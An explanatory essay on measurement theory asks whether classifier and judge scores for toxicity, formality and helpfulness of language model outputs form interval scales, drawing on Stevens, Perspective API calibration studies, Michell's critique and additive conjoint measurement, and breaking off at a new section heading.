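# Can toxicity, formality and helpfulness in language model outputs be measured on an interval scale?

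## What a score of 0.7 claims

Language models produce far more text than people could check by hand, so developers and researchers score much of it by machine. A classifier or a second language model gives each output a number for an attribute such as toxicity, formality or helpfulness. Researchers average these numbers over thousands of outputs, subtract one model's average from another's, and present the difference as a gain in safety or quality. This arithmetic treats the scores as an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the attribute, as they do for temperature in degrees Celsius. It is far from obvious that toxicity can be measured this way. Physicists and psychologists were already arguing about whether loudness could be in the 1930s.

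Suppose a classifier gives a chatbot reply a toxicity score of 0.7. A reader might conclude that the reply is more toxic than one with a score of 0.6. They might also conclude that going from 0.6 to 0.7 is as large an increase in toxicity as going from 0.2 to 0.3, that the reply is twice as toxic as one with 0.35, or that seven people in ten would object to it. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. Even if the classifier ranks every text correctly, that supports only the first conclusion.

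### Four kinds of scale

The usual way of sorting such conclusions comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members ended up divided over a loudness scale Stevens had helped build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and that the useful question is what kind of scale the rule produces. He distinguished four kinds of scale by how much one can change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. Temperature can illustrate all four.

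| Scale | Allowed transformation | Example | What the numbers carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers painted on weather stations | Which station is which |
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving transformation | 1 = cold, 2 = mild, 3 = warm, 4 = hot | Which day was warmer |
| Interval | Linear: x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit | How one rise in temperature compares with another |
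| Ratio | Multiplication only: x′ = ax, with a positive | Kelvins, counted from absolute zero | How many times one temperature exceeds another |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales, the first rise equals the second. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" reflects the choice of scale, not the weather. If toxicity scores formed an interval scale, a researcher could compare improvements between models but still could not call one reply twice as toxic as another.

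Scale type depends on the measuring procedure, and an attribute may have more structure than a given procedure detects. The Mohs hardness scale, for example, is based on a scratch test that shows only which minerals scratch which others, while later tests by Brinell, Vickers and others put hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Similarly, if a toxicity classifier's scores only ranked outputs, that would not prove that toxicity has no intervals.

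### When a comparison of averages means something

In measurement theory, a statement about scores is meaningful if it stays true under every transformation the scale allows. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces the idea to Stevens's argument that researchers should rely only on statistics that stay the same across equally legitimate sets of numbers. Finding out which sets are legitimate takes empirical work, which Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, split into two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the observed relations at all, such as a listener's judgments of which of two sounds is louder. The second is to establish how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers, which determines the scale type. Researchers cannot infer the scale type from the scores alone, because 0.7 looks the same on every kind of scale.

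Take two models with two outputs each. Model A's outputs have toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and model B's have 0.4 and 0.5.

| Version of the scores | Model A | Model B | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 and 0.9, mean 0.50 | 0.4 and 0.5, mean 0.45 | A |
| Square roots | 0.32 and 0.95, mean 0.63 | 0.63 and 0.71, mean 0.67 | B |
| Multiplied by 10, plus 1 | 2 and 10, mean 6.0 | 5 and 6, mean 5.5 | A |

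Taking square roots keeps all four outputs in the same order but makes B the more toxic model on average. Model A has the higher mean exactly when the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is larger than the gap between 0.1 and 0.4. In the original scores, the upper gap is 0.4 and the lower gap is 0.3. After square roots, the upper gap shrinks to 0.24 and the lower gap grows to 0.32. A comparison of means is therefore a comparison of intervals, and a researcher who knows only the order of the texts has no grounds for preferring one row of the table to another. Linear transformations don't change which model has the higher mean, because they stretch every gap by the same factor.

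Some conclusions depend only on the order of the scores. Model A produced the most toxic of the four outputs, and no order-preserving transformation can change that, so a safety team that cares about the single worst reply already knows which model did worse. Statisticians who objected to Stevens are right that any numbers can be averaged, whatever their origin, but the problem here is inferring "A is more toxic on average" from "A has the higher average score".

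### What the number may stand for

A toxicity score between 0 and 1 can come from at least six sources, which this report has so far not distinguished.

| Source of the number | What 0.7 then stands for |
|---|---|
| A classifier's confidence | The classifier puts the probability that the text belongs to the class "toxic" at 70%, given the texts and labels from which it learned |
| The share of readers | Seven readers in ten would call the text toxic |
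| A mean rating | Readers' choices on a graded scale average 70% of the way from bottom to top |
| A latent score | A statistical model, fitted to many ratings, places the text at this point on a rescaled range |
| A judge's stated number | A language model wrote "0.7" in answer to a request for a score |
| A reward model's output | A model that learned from people's choices between answers gave this value, after someone squeezed its output into the range 0 to 1 |

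Several of these are good scales of something. The share of readers who object is one count divided by another, and Luce and Suppes treat counting as the strictest case, an absolute scale, where even the unit is fixed. A difference of 0.1 in that share is one reader in ten anywhere on the scale. But the share measures how many people object. It takes a further argument to show that equal differences in the share are equal differences in toxicity, and that argument can fail even on ranking, since the text that more readers object to may not be the more toxic one.

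Imagine ten readers who rate texts from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), where any rating above 0 counts as calling the text toxic. All ten give a mild sneer a 1. A cruel political joke splits them, with five ratings of 4 and five of 0. By share of readers the sneer scores 1.0 and the joke 0.5. By mean rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sneer scores 0.25 and the joke 0.5. The texts have exchanged places, so no order-preserving transformation, let alone a linear one, can turn one score into the other. (The joke's lead in the mean rating itself assumes that "mildly toxic" lies less than halfway from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", which is again an assumption about intervals.)

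Readers often disagree about how toxic a text is. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. They labelled 53% of the data set "not toxic", 39% "slightly" or "moderately" toxic, and 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic.

For each category of harm, the safety filters on Google's Gemini models return separate probability and severity scores, both between 0 and 1. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, either score can be high while the other is low. One sample response shows a harassment probability of 0.716 and a harassment severity of 0.308. Both are labelled "medium", so the same label can cover very different numbers on the two scales. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me"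 and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader may consider the second more severe.

The filter uses one or both scores to decide whether to block a reply, depending on how a developer accesses the model. The programming interface of Google's cloud platform uses both by default. The platform's settings console uses probability alone, as does the separate Gemini interface that *Safety settings* covers. A developer who reports that "the filter scored this reply 0.7" does not say which score it was, which is the most important detail.

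### What Perspective API scores report

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, did much to make 0-to-1 toxicity scores familiar. It opened in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that relied on it to evaluate language models. The service is now in its last month. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw promises to keep it running until December 31, 2026, but offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

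Google's descriptions of the score differ slightly. An archived Perspective API home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines it as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic". A later version of the page describes models that score a phrase by "the perceived impact the text may have in a conversation". Likelihood fits the share of readers who would find the text toxic, whereas impact sounds closer to how toxic the text is. The definition of toxicity mixes the two, since a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion.

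Jigsaw's method of collecting labels favours interpreting a score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw released a large set of rated comments, most of which it had shown to between 3 and 10 people each. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. With so few raters, the share is a coarse measurement of any one comment. Three raters can produce a share of two thirds or one, but nothing in between. With ten randomly chosen raters and a true share of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14.

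According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, the company normalised Perspective scores on a data set that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 expresses the model's confidence that a comment is toxic under an assumed even split. It does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score does not correspond to the prevalence of toxic text, its severity, or agreement among annotators. Real forums do not have an even split, and the probability that a comment is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are. If 0.7 is exactly right for the even split, the odds are 7 to 3. On a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 27, or a probability of about 21%. Where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the probability is about 2%.

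This correction preserves the order of the texts but is not linear, so equal steps in probability on one forum become unequal steps on another. On the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds), the correction only adds a constant, so equal steps stay equal. Both statements assume that the classifier's evidence is equally good on every forum. Whether equal intervals stay equal across forums therefore depends on whether researchers use probabilities or logits, and in many papers they make this choice without comment.

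A Perspective score can be much higher than the probability that annotators would call a text toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) sampled 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet toxic or not, without seeing the scores. The researchers then fitted a curve from the score to the probability that a majority of the five would say "toxic". A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2. On tweets held back from the fitting, recalibration cut the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probabilities, from 0.25 to 0.06. These results come from one election and one version of Perspective.

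Vidgen and colleagues conclude from this that such scores are usually ordinal, not interval. They take "interval" to mean that a doubled score should indicate twice the likelihood of abuse, but that defines a ratio scale. Degrees Celsius, which form an interval scale, would fail the same test. They are still right that a doubled score does not show that abuse is twice as likely. They add that it does not show that the abuse is twice as strong either. Recalibration cannot fix this second problem, because the calibration curve maps scores to probabilities, not to strength.

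"Probability of toxicity" is ambiguous. The fitted curve gives the chance that most of five annotators object to a text, which differs from the share of readers who object. If annotators judge independently, the chance that a majority objects is 50% for a text that 50% of readers object to, 84% for a text at 70%, and 99% for a text at 90%. Two equal increases of 20 points in the share of readers therefore raise the majority probability by 34 points and then by 15. Both measures rank these texts in the same order, but averaging one can lead to a different conclusion than averaging the other.

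Jigsaw eventually ran a public competition on severity alone, using about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. San José State University's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* reports that entrants' scores had to match human rankings of pairs of comments. The stated reason was that people may set different thresholds for "toxic". *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), which compares several models on the resulting data, also starts from the difficulty of giving a comment an absolute label. Asking people which of two comments is worse removes the need for a shared threshold, but the answers only put comments in order, and any intervals between them have to come from another source.

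### Equal intervals and stability

People use a score of 0.7 as if it meant the same thing each time. For that to hold across raters, a 0.7 from one person or judge must mark the same amount of the attribute as a 0.7 from another. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators all had weeks of training and the same definition, yet their individual counts of toxic tweets in the same sample of 1,000 ranged from 12 to 103.

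Stability across contexts concerns the circumstances in which a text appears or a rater scores it, such as the language, the surrounding conversation, the platform and the response format. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An unchanged score can also hide a failure of this kind. Perspective typically received a sentence by itself, so it gave a phrase the same score whether it was banter between friends or an attack on a stranger, although readers would judge the two quite differently.

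The scoring model can change as well. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text openings for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Google ties its current Gemini filters to particular model versions and does not change them after release. This protects comparisons within a version, but Google may change the filter when the next model comes out. The same score may also mean different things for different categories within one system. Unitary, a content-moderation company, tells customers in *How to select thresholds* that its scores are uncalibrated, and that 0.7 for a Pepe the Frog image need not mean the same prevalence as 0.7 for a Confederate flag.

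None of these failures bears directly on whether intervals are equal. The Mohs scale is stable, since mineralogists who run the scratch test on the same stones should get the same order, but its steps are not equal steps in hardness. Similarly, a classifier that never changes could always return the square root of a text's true toxicity. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both have equal intervals, yet a reading of 20 is mild in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit. Two judges may differ in the same way, with each spacing texts properly but one giving systematically higher numbers. Comparing model A's average from one judge with model B's average from the other is then worthless, even though either judge alone would have ranked the models correctly.

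Both requirements matter when someone tries to correct an unstable score. If two judges score the same attribute on interval scales, two texts that both have scored are enough to convert between their scores, apart from random error, just as the melting and boiling points of water are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose the first judge gives the two texts 0.2 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.5. Halving the first judge's score and adding 0.2 converts it to the second judge's scale, so a 0.7 becomes 0.55. If the scores only rank texts, the same two texts show only that the second judge's score for the 0.7 reply should be above 0.5.

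## Whether these attributes have equal intervals to measure

Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, separates two complaints that critics often confuse. The first is that ratings may put texts in the right order but distort the distances between them. The second is that the attribute itself may have no distances to measure. A critic who suspects that happiness ratings rise with the logarithm of happiness is making only the first complaint, and must reject the second, because a mere order has no logarithm. Similarly, if a classifier always returned the square root of a text's true toxicity, squaring its scores would restore the right spacing, but describing the fault this way assumes that toxicity has a right spacing.

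In 1921 the psychologist Edwin Boring gave the name "quantity objection" to the complaint that an attribute may have no equal intervals to measure. If the objection holds for toxicity, developers cannot get an interval scale by hiring more raters or building a better judge. One reply could still be more toxic than another, but not by any definite amount.

### Fechner and his critics

The objection took its modern form in a dispute over sensations. In 1860, Gustav Fechner claimed that he could measure the intensity of a sensation. His method relied on people's ability to judge when two differences are equal. *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887) describes an experimenter who shows an observer a dim surface and a bright one, then adjusts a third until it seems to lie halfway between them. The two smaller differences look equal, so the whole difference counts as two units. Fechner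 thought astronomers had done much the same when they sorted stars by eye into classes that looked equally far apart in brightness. Measurements with light meters later showed that the steps matched equal ratios of physical brightness, not equal differences, so the astronomers could not simply have been judging physical differences.

Jules Tannery, a French mathematician, objected that sensations lack the homogeneity of lengths. A metre added to ten metres is the same as a metre added to a hundred. But if someone holds an object that grows steadily hotter, the warmth eventually turns into pain, and pain is not just more warmth. Johannes von Kries thought it made no sense to say that one pain is ten times as strong as another, or that two increases in sensation are equal, just as it makes no sense to ask what length equals one second. People could agree to treat two increases as equal, but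 that would be a convention, and any dispute about whether it was correct would be over words.

Fechner dismissed philosophical objections of this kind as "mere writing in the sand". His examples show that observers can pick a midpoint when asked for one. Von Kries could accept that and still doubt that the observers had discovered two equal intervals, since they might only share a habit of answering.

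### Four versions of the objection

Larroulet Philippi finds four different arguments in this tradition, which he calls extensiveness, conceivability, causal bases and homogeneity.

A paragraph's toxicity is not the sum of the toxicity of its sentences, but this is no argument against equal intervals in toxicity. The argument would require extensiveness, which means that a thing gets its degree of an attribute from its parts, as a planet gets its mass from the masses of its parts. Boring summarised the objection by saying that a strong sensation does not contain weaker ones as a heavy weight contains lighter ones. The requirement is untenable because it would rule out density and temperature. Half a cup of tea, for example, is as hot as the full cup.

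Arguments from conceivability rely on what people can imagine. Von Kries could not picture two increases in sensation as equal and expected any impartial person to agree, but Fechner evidently could picture it. As Larroulet Philippi says, critics need to give a reason why nobody should think of the attribute as a quantity, not just report that they themselves don't.

One comment may be toxic because of a slur and another because of a threat, but this alone does not show that toxicity has no intervals. The argument from causal bases, which began with Tannery's explanation that different nerves are involved in heat and pain, holds that an attribute whose degrees have different causes is not a quantity. It would be rash to declare all such attributes unmeasurable, because they include fragility and fitness. Objects can be fragile because of their irregular atomic structure or because of weak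 bonds between their molecules, and animals can owe their fitness to long legs or good eyesight.

Homogeneity is harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone denies that two increases must be increases in the same thing before one can compare their size. But it is hard to say what "the same thing" means. A wooden rod and a metal rod are different kinds of object, yet their lengths are comparable, so it is the attribute that has to be the same, not the objects. Tannery called warmth and pain entirely different, then allowed that the sensations in between differ to a lesser degree, but he did not say how much difference is too much for a comparison.

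### Michell's argument

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has given the homogeneity argument its most careful modern form and applied it to abilities, personality traits and attitudes. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. In a quantity, the differences between degrees vary only in amount, never in kind.
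2. Some attributes have degrees that fall in order, although the steps between them differ in kind.
3. Steps that differ in kind are not equal, and neither is one larger than another.
4. Measurement needs those comparisons between steps, so nobody can measure such an attribute.

He calls this sort of attribute a heterogeneous order, and takes an example from Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal run from the most specific to the least, because each includes the next. But what distinguishes humans from other primates is different in kind from what distinguishes primates from other mammals, not more or less of the same thing.

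Michell's most detailed case, which Larroulet Philippi examines, is a scale of how independently elderly people can live. It lists twelve abilities, including climbing stairs, bathing, walking and bowel control. A person who can do everything another person can, plus one more thing, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe, and Michell sees no single quantity of independence that each loss reduces by a certain amount. He makes the same point about mathematics tests, where harder questions require different knowledge and strategies rather than more of what the easy ones require.

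### The comparison with temperature

Optimists answer that temperature once seemed just as unlikely to be measurable on an interval scale. People knew only hotter and colder, and early instruments showed that temperature had changed but not by how much. Scientists took centuries to move from these instruments to thermometers, and no single test established that the intervals were equal. They proposed relations between temperature and other quantities, shielded their instruments from disturbances such as air pressure, and checked whether the resulting numbers predicted well. Stenner and colleagues maintain in *Causal Rasch models* (2013) that no attribute in the history of science was "born quantitative", and throughout the paper they compare their own work on measuring reading ability with thermometry.

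Michell accepts that temperature is a quantity. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, he says, but these are differences between states of a substance, and temperature is a separate attribute. Different substances melt and boil at different temperatures, so a substance's state must depend on other properties too. He also denies that we can infer anything about other ordered attributes from the success with temperature. Prisons can be more or less secure, and songs more or less romantic, but nobody should assume in advance that security and romance are quantities.

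He is right that one success does not guarantee another. But his argument relies on the impression that the steps differ in kind, and the history of temperature weakens that impression. Medieval followers of Aristotle were confident, but mistaken, that each degree of heat was a different quality and that a body changed temperature by losing one quality and gaining another.

### What an optimist has to show

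Larroulet Philippi rejects Michell's account of what such an attribute is. If independence is only a set of abilities, the scale does not even put people in order. Someone who can bathe but not walk is neither more nor less independent than someone who can walk but not bathe, and the two are not equally independent either. By the same reasoning, if toxicity is only the set of offences in a text, a comment with a slur but no threat cannot be ranked against a comment with a threat but no slur. Michell's argument is meant to show that these attributes are merely ordinal, but it would leave many pairs of people or texts with no order at all.

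Psychologists who design tests usually define an ability differently, as an unobserved property that they postulate to help explain why people pass some questions and fail others. On this view, climbing stairs and bathing are signs of independence rather than parts of it, and the signs can differ in kind even when independence varies only in amount. Michell's argument does not apply to a property of this sort.

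But it is easy to postulate a property, and Larroulet Philippi thinks optimists must then test whether it is a quantity. He offers the seismologist Charles Richter as an example to follow. Earlier scales graded earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as public panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, and were open to the same objection as Michell's list of abilities. In 1935 Richter proposed that a single magnitude underlay the largest swing recorded by a particular kind of seismometer. He corrected for distance and held other influences roughly constant by using only earthquakes and instruments in Southern California. His proposal could be tested because it implied that stations in different places should assign the same magnitude to an earthquake, and that the ratio between two earthquakes' recorded swings should be the same at every distance. Passing these tests was only a first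 step, and later work outside California revealed problems with the various magnitude scales.

A toxicity rating that mixes slurs, insults and threats resembles the older earthquake scales. To follow Richter, a researcher could propose that toxicity is whatever makes readers leave a discussion, after correcting for topic, audience and platform. The same comment should then get the same toxicity score whichever forum's data are used. If it did not, the researcher would have to improve the corrections or give up the proposal.

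Critics cited by Larroulet Philippi say that few researchers in the human sciences do this kind of work. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by rule, because it lets anyone with a scoring rule claim to have measured something. Of 44 psychology books he found in one university library, 39 defined measurement along these lines, and none used the definition common in physics, the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. Michell thinks the evidence favours the view that psychological attributes are only ordered, whereas Larroulet Philippi thinks the question is open. Both put the burden of proof on whoever claims to measure a quantity.

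### Toxicity and formality

Most people would probably rank a comment that calls a politician an idiot as less toxic than one that calls an ethnic group vermin, and rank both below one that urges readers to burn down that group's homes. The step from insult to dehumanisation changes what the writer says about the target, from a low opinion of a person to a denial that a group is human. With the step to a call for violence, the writer goes from describing people to urging an attack on them. These seem to be different kinds of step, and if toxicity is simply a position in this ranking, Michell's argument applies in full and nobody could say whether the second step is as large as the first.

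Michell's own answer about ice and steam suggests a solution. Solid lead can be hotter than steam, so whether something is a solid or a gas does not determine its temperature. Similarly, the kind of content a text contains may not determine how toxic it is. "Whoever scheduled this meeting should be shot" is formally a call for violence, but most colleagues would find it less toxic than a calm essay describing a minority as vermin. If so, insult, dehumanisation and incitement are kinds of text rather than degrees of toxicity.

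Anyone who claims that toxicity has equal intervals must still say what the three kinds of text have more or less of. This could be the harm a text is likely to cause its targets, or the distress it causes readers. The two measures could space the texts differently, or even rank them differently. An openly violent post that nobody will act on may distress many readers, while a measured argument for stripping people of their rights may upset fewer but do more harm. "Toxicity" could mean either, so a researcher has to choose one before asking whether the intervals are equal. The case for equal intervals looks stronger within one kind of text, such as a series of increasingly harsh insults, than across all three.

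Formality differs because it depends on several features. A writer can make an email more formal by removing contractions, replacing slang, writing longer sentences or addressing the reader by title. These changes differ in kind but tend to occur together. For example, someone who opens with "Dear Professor" is unlikely to continue with "gonna". This gives some support to the idea that the features reflect one underlying property, perhaps the social distance a writer keeps from the reader.

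Even if every formal feature became more common as formality increased, this would establish only an order. Replacing every formality value with its square root would preserve the pattern. To choose between the two sets of values, a researcher would need a theory of how fast each feature should increase with formality. Formal features also don't always occur together. A message that opens with "yo" and continues in legal prose is more formal than an ordinary email in one respect and less formal in another, so its overall formality depends on how much weight each respect gets.

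### Helpfulness and the problem of several dimensions

Helpfulness raises this problem most sharply. It is one of many concepts that Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, call multidimensional, because how far they apply depends on several underlying respects. Democracy, one of their examples, depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and independent courts. Chatbot answers may differ in accuracy, completeness and relevance, and how much each matters depends on what the user is trying to do. A nurse checking a dose needs accuracy above all, while a novelist collecting ideas may accept some bad ones in a long list.

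If one answer is at least as good as another in all three respects and better in one, it is more helpful for any purpose that values all three, however they are weighted. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. Counting the respects in which each answer wins can fail to rank the rest consistently, even with only three answers.

| Place | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
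| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose answer A beats B on accuracy and relevance, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and relevance. If the answer that wins on more dimensions ranks higher, the ranking goes in a circle. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explore the analogy between combining dimensions and combining people's preferences, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting carries over. Suppose a rule uses only the rankings on each dimension and must handle every possible pattern of them. It must also rank an answer above any other that it beats on every dimension, compare two answers without looking at any others, and let no single dimension always decide. With three or more answers, no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent order.

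A weighted average avoids the circle, but it needs more than rankings. Suppose one answer scores 0.85 for accuracy and 0.04 for completeness, while another scores 0.50 and 0.36. With equal weights, the averages are 0.445 and 0.43, so the first answer wins. If the completeness scores only show order, their square roots, 0.2 and 0.6, are equally valid. Using these, the averages become 0.525 and 0.55, and the second answer wins. So even the order of two individual answers can depend on the intervals within one dimension.

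The dimensions of one concept may also have different types of scale, a complication that Hedden and Nebel study. For example, accuracy could be measured as the share of an answer's claims that are true, while relevance might only be ranked. Knowing the exact share of true claims would not show how far apart the ranked answers are in relevance.

A composite therefore has a defensible single order when its dimensions all rank the outputs the same way, or when there is a good reason to weight them in a particular way. The purpose of the measurement can sometimes provide that reason. For example, if a company knows how many minutes its staff lose to each error and each omission, it can rank answers by the expected time they save. This scale also has equal intervals, because its unit is the minute, but it measures only the time saved by these staff on this task, so the novelist would need a different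 scale.

Researchers don't have to combine the dimensions. In his review of Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, Shalizi points out that scientists measure positions in space, even though a position takes three coordinates and is not a single magnitude. He thinks Michell defines measurement too narrowly, although he agrees that psychologists have usually claimed to measure single magnitudes and have not shown that they can. A developer could likewise report accuracy, completeness and relevance separately. Each would still need its own evidence for equal intervals, but nobody would have to decide how many omissions are as bad as one error.

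### Intervals by definition

A researcher can also obtain equal intervals by stipulating a definition of the attribute. Suppose a publisher defines the informality of a text as the number of contractions and slang words per hundred words. A rise from 2 to 4 is then exactly as large as a rise from 6 to 8, and the quantity objection does not apply, because the publisher is counting words. Von Kries allowed this kind of measurement, provided that everyone recognised the convention. However, the equality holds only for this index. Readers may not notice the two changes equally, and an equally reasonable index of informality may not show them as equal.

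Stipulation is riskier when the levels differ in kind. If an insult counts as 1, dehumanisation as 2 and a call for violence as 3, a model that produces one insult and one call for violence has the same average as a model that produces two dehumanising comments. If a call for violence counts as 5, the first model has the higher average. Studying the texts cannot show whether 3 or 5 is correct, because the number depends on how much worse someone considers a call for violence to be. A platform may have good reasons for choosing 5, but it should present the average as the result of a policy.

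If toxicity is defined by readers' reactions, whether it has equal intervals depends on the reaction. The share of readers who leave a discussion has equal intervals, as any share does, but it can change with the readers even if the text stays the same. Measuring the strength of readers' distress raises the quantity objection again, because distress is a feeling, and Fechner and von Kries disagreed about whether feelings have comparable intervals.

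## What evidence would show equal intervals

Fechner relied on observers to judge when two differences in sensation were equal, and von Kries doubted that they discovered anything by making such judgments. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that researchers can sometimes establish equal intervals without these judgments. When two factors combine to produce an attribute, it can be enough to judge which of two things has more of that attribute. According to Luce and Suppes, the economist Gérard Debreu had already shown in 1960 how to construct an interval scale of utility from people's indifference between options.

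Luce and Tukey's method, additive conjoint measurement, uses trade-offs between factors instead of physical addition. The physicist Norman Campbell had argued that measurement requires physical addition, as when someone puts two lumps of clay on the same scale pan. Nobody knows how to do this with the toxicity of two comments.

### From order to a unit

The toxicity of a sentence like "Your comment is very stupid" depends on the harshness of the adjective and the strength of the adverb. If readers find "very foolish" exactly as toxic as "slightly stupid", then going from "foolish" to "stupid" adds as much toxicity as going from "slightly" to "very". If they also find "very stupid" exactly as toxic as "slightly idiotic", then going from "stupid" to "idiotic" adds the same amount. The two steps in harshness are therefore equal, although nobody compared them directly.

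A researcher could then find an adjective that is as toxic with "slightly" as "idiotic" is with "very", and so on. Luce and Suppes call such a series a standard sequence and compare it to the centimetre marks on a ruler.

The argument assumes that changing "slightly" to "very" adds the same amount of toxicity whichever adjective follows. Researchers can test this assumption by checking what it implies about how the texts rank in toxicity.

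### The four conditions

Here (a, x) is the text with adjective a and adverb x, "≥" means "is at least as toxic as" and "~" means "is exactly as toxic as". Readers' judgments must rank all the texts without cycles. If the judgments also meet four further conditions, an additive scale is guaranteed to exist.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | If (a, x) ≥ (b, x), then (a, y) ≥ (b, y), and likewise for adverbs | An adjective that is harsher with one adverb is harsher with all of them |
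| Double cancellation | If (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x) | Two trade-offs between adjectives and adverbs imply a third |
| Solvability | For any a, b and x, there is a y such that (a, x) ~ (b, y), and likewise for adjectives | Some adverb exactly offsets any change of adjective, and the reverse |
| Archimedean condition | If y is stronger than x and (aₙ₊₁, x) ~ (aₙ, y) for every n, then for any b, some aₙ has (aₙ, x) ≥ (b, x) | Enough equal steps will cover any difference, however large |

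Double cancellation looks arbitrary, but any additive rule implies it. Let f(a) be what the adjective contributes and g(x) what the adverb contributes, so that the toxicity of a text is f(a) + g(x). The two premises are then:

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Adding the two lines puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides, and cancelling them leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion. This holds for any values of f and g, so one genuine violation rules out every additive rule.

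Solvability is hard to satisfy in language because English does not have an adverb for every degree, but speakers can coin new ones. Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, gives the example of shoes that look "foot-shatteringly uncomfortable". Theorists also use a weaker condition, which requires an exact match only where one available adverb is too strong and another too weak. The Archimedean condition would fail if no number of equal steps up from "foolish" could reach a racial slur. Some people may think of slurs this way, but a finite list of texts could not prove them right.

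### One order that passes and one that fails

Suppose readers rank nine texts from 1, the least toxic, to 9, the most toxic.

| | slightly | very | extremely |
|---|---|---|---|
| foolish | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| stupid | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| idiotic | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. "Very foolish" is more toxic than "slightly stupid", and "extremely stupid" is more toxic than "very idiotic". Double cancellation then requires "extremely foolish" to be more toxic than "slightly idiotic", and it is, with a rank of 6 compared with 5. The whole order can also be reproduced by adding a score for the adjective to a score for the adverb, for example 0, 2 and 6 for "foolish", "stupid" and "idiotic", and 0, 3 and 8 for "slightly", "very" and "extremely".

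Now let readers swap the two texts in the middle of the ranking.

| | slightly | very | extremely |
|---|---|---|---|
| foolish | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| stupid | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| idiotic | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Independence and both premises still hold, but "extremely foolish" is now less toxic than "slightly idiotic". No additive scores can produce this order. The first premise means that going from "slightly" to "very" adds more toxicity than going from "foolish" to "stupid". The second means that going from "very" to "extremely" adds more than going from "stupid" to "idiotic". Going from "slightly" to "extremely" must therefore add more than going from "foolish" to "idiotic", which would make "extremely foolish" more toxic than "slightly idiotic".

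### What the theorem delivers

If all the conditions hold, Luce and Tukey's representation theorem guarantees that additive scores exist. It also shows that the only changes that keep the scores additive are multiplying both sets by the same positive number and adding a constant to each set. The total score of a text is therefore unique up to a linear transformation, which makes it an interval scale.

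Nine texts are too few to fix the intervals. The first table above also fits adjective scores of 0, 2 and 20 with adverb scores of 0, 3 and 22. In the original scores, the step from "stupid" to "idiotic" is twice the step from "foolish" to "stupid". In the new ones it is nine times as large, yet the order of the nine texts is the same. Solvability rules out such alternatives by supplying texts in between, each of which adds a comparison that the scores must satisfy. With a finite set of texts, a researcher can write every comparison as a linear inequality and solve the system by a known procedure, as *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) explains. The range of solutions shows how precisely the data determine the intervals, and that range can be very wide even when a design passes every test.

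### Parallel lines

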